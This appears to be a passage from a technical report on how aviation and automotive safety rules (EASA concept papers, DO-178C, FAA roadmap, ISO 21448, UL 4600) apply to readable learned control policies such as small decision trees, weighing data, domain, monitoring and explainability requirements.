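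Most such proofs concern source code, but the aircraft runs what the compiler produces from it. Military Embedded Systems notes that proofs about this compiled code need more justification, particularly if they replace unit tests. The question is complex enough to have its own guidance, FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020). NASA's *DO-333 case studies* contain worked examples that NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected developers to need more help than the supplement gave them.

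For the cart-pole tree, a proof that the code returns the push required by L1 to L3 is a good candidate for this kind of credit. The proof would be very easy and would replace tests that were not informative to begin with. The proof by Schilling and colleagues that the pole stays within 0.06 radians of vertical is far more valuable for safety, but it depends on the equations of the cart. It would probably count as evidence that the requirements themselves are right, which engineers establish for the whole system, not just its software.

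### Which policies count as machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's official description of the rule-making task, adopts it as the basis for future rules. EASA reasons that requirements alone can't fully specify a learned function, so developers also need evidence about the data and the learning process. It calls this learning assurance.

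EASA considers rule-based software easier to verify than opaque learned models, and its paper isn't aimed at rule-based algorithms that are already certified. A learned tree is unlikely to benefit from this. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data, so the definition depends on how a policy was produced, not on whether anyone can read it. If an engineer had worked out the three cart-pole lines from the physics of a pendulum, they would be ordinary software. The same lines from VIPER are a product of machine learning and need different evidence, even though both controllers would behave identically. This makes some sense, because the engineer would have a reason for each number.

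Symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit base of knowledge, is also covered. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue of the concept paper, EASA distinguishes such systems from traditional programs in which people write every rule by hand.

Programs written by language models are harder to classify. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. A developer might therefore argue that the language model is only a tool and the finished program is ordinary code. Under current thinking, this is probably the most promising route to certification for readable policies, because a short program is much easier to check independently than a network. But full verification would have to include the requirements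 that matter in use, and the proofs for the steel-rolling programs didn't cover whether the slab ever reached its target thickness.

The 2024 paper also limits where learned components may be used. EASA will not at first accept airborne components at levels A or B if they use supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples. It will accept unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at level D. It left reinforcement learning for later. These limits are the same for a three-leaf tree as for a network with a million weights.

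### The operating domain and its data

Developers can't trace each output of a learned model to a requirement, so EASA has them declare an operational design domain, which lists the parameters and ranges within which the model has to work. According to the blog post on the third issue, EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability. The domain is an engineering limit because it determines what data the developers need, and it would also become a legal limit if the approval covered only those conditions.

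The range of one parameter may depend on another, which is essential for control policies. Suppose engineers declare that a pole may lean up to 12 degrees and rotate at up to 2 radians per second. This domain includes a pole that leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and rotates at 2 radians per second, which falls. A better domain would allow fast rotation only near vertical, but the tree's thresholds don't show where to draw that border. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines such domains by the kinds of data a product may encounter. EASA's list of these kinds includes edge cases, outliers and novelties.

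Developers then have to show that their data are complete and representative. These two requirements conflict when a condition is rare. If a strong gust occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs, a representative set of 100,000 runs contains about ten gusts, too few to cover every strength and direction. Adding thousands of simulated gusts makes the set more complete but less representative. EASA allows developers to fill gaps with synthetic data, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate in rare states.

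The declared domain can be wrong, so experts have to review whether its parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. EASA doesn't prescribe how developers should meet these objectives, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this as an open question. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners to find practical methods. MLEAP covered data completeness, performance on new data and robustness.

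EASA has also studied formal proof for learned models, in a project with Collins Aerospace called ForMuLA. EASA says the project addressed its objectives on the stability of learning algorithms and trained models. A stable model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but a tree doesn't do this at its thresholds. A strict stability requirement could therefore be harder to meet with a readable tree than with a network whose output changes smoothly.

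### What explainability is for

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The right explanation depends on who needs it. A pilot needs information that is useful in the moment, which a decision tree's angular-speed threshold probably isn't. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of the system's inner workings, which a readable policy provides with little extra work.

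The purposes EASA lists for this second group include finding a model's limits and identifying poor performance in some areas of the input space. A printed tree is a good start on finding the limits, since a reviewer can compare its leaves with the declared domain and list the recommendations that no data support. To identify poor performance, the reviewer also has to know what a good action would have been.

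Explainability is one part of EASA's framework, alongside learning assurance and the safety assessment. The amount of evidence required depends on how critical the function is and how much authority the system has. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they have to address the remaining risk in other ways. The framework therefore doesn't automatically rule out unreadable policies, and it still requires data over the operating domain for readable ones.

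According to the blog post, the third issue proposes letting a system drop one assurance level if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. This reduction depends on the system's effect on safety, so an unreadable network could qualify too.

### The state of the aviation rules

The FAA is at an earlier stage than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. A frozen tree and a frozen network are both in the first group. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to tell it early about any use of AI, and that it expected to be directly involved in such projects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*,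 a research report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

Industry is writing its own standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983, through a joint committee of the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date in their slides, but EUROCAE (2026) still lists the standard as under development in its annual report from that month.

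| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025 for consultation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Public consultation in August and September 2025, still a draft in June 2026 |
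| FAA roadmap | Version I, apparently with no successor |

The EASA proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out general specifications. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to each area of aviation.

### Road vehicles and unknown hazards

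Standards for cars deal more directly with situations nobody has thought of. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because the specification has gaps or the system doesn't perform well enough. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios and then make them safe. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* gives the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones.

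The braking tree from the section on generalisation, for example, has data only up to 30 metres per second, and it brakes too late at 40. This hazard remains unknown until someone thinks to check for it. They can then add a leaf for higher speeds or limit the system to 30 metres per second.

A reader could find this hazard in a minute, because the tree includes speed and its last leaf has no upper limit. A wet road that doubles the stopping distance is much harder to find this way, because the tree doesn't include the road surface. Readability therefore helps most with unknown scenarios that involve variables already in the rule.

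Two newer documents broaden the approach. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a technology, so a company could cite a policy's readability as evidence but would have to state which claim it supports. A short tree is good evidence that reviewers can see every action the policy may take, but the claim that the policy acts safely in every condition it may meet needs other evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including data, assurance arguments and measures during operation.

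### Four ways to deal with uncertain coverage

When engineers can't show that a policy works everywhere, they can narrow its operating domain, collect more evidence, add a monitor or watch the system in service. The rules combine these in different proportions:

| | Operating domain | Evidence before approval | Monitor | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Set at system level | Tests of the requirements, including abnormal inputs | Only if a requirement calls for one | Left to other aviation rules |
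| EASA concept paper | Declared parameters and ranges | Complete and representative data | Detects inputs outside the domain | Recorded data and safety monitoring |
| ISO 21448 | Can be narrowed to remove a known hazard | Tests of known scenarios, estimate of the remaining risk | One possible remedy | Process for observing and resolving problems |
| UL 4600 | Part of the safety case | Whatever the argument needs | Must handle departures from the domain | Indicators that track whether the claims hold |

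Restricting the conditions in which a system may operate is the easiest remedy, but it constrains only the operators. An operator can obey a rule against flying in strong winds and still meet an unexpected gust, so the system also needs a monitor to detect when it has left the permitted conditions and a fallback controller that is safe outside them. In-service surveillance finds problems that nobody predicted, but usually only after they have happened, and it can take decades to find a fault that appears once in 28 million flight hours. Surveillance works best when engineers can also repair the fault reliably, which is easier when the control policy is readable.

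### The debate over easier approval

No regulator seems to have proposed a lighter route for learned policies that people can read, though there is a reasonable case for one. EASA's 2024 paper limits learned components because there is little experience with its guidance and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives aren't available yet. Some of those objectives may be easier to meet for a three-leaf tree, but the limits keep it out of the most critical functions too. Reviewers can trace each line of such a tree, question every derived requirement and see what the controller will do if a sensor fails. A regulator is also less likely to know as little about a one-page rule as the FAA knew about MCAS. A lighter route would also encourage companies to choose simpler designs where these work equally well.

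The main objection to exempting readable policies from the data requirements is that being able to read a threshold doesn't make it better supported. If training never included a pole at 10 degrees, the evidence about that state is missing, whether the policy is a tree or a network. An exemption would remove evidence where reading can't replace it. The capture-the-flag experiments also give little reason to expect reviewers to find faults reliably by reading.

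A lighter route would also need a definition of "readable", and companies would have an incentive to exploit it. The thermostat policy for Tucson is a decision tree, but it has 3,291 nodes. The Ms. Pac-Man tree is short, but its inputs are unnamed numbers from a neural network, so most of the decision happens inside the network, where nobody can read it. A limit on size alone would admit the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Companies might also replace a network with a worse-performing tree because the tree was easier to get approved.

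Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different duties. A short policy should get credit for the work its form makes unnecessary. If a reviewer can follow the whole cart-pole tree, a separate study to explain its individual decisions adds little. Learned trees with a proof over the declared domain could also be eligible for approval at the highest levels, as long as networks with an equally strong proof are too. But for a pole rotating at 2 radians per second, an assessor should require the same evidence for trees and networks.
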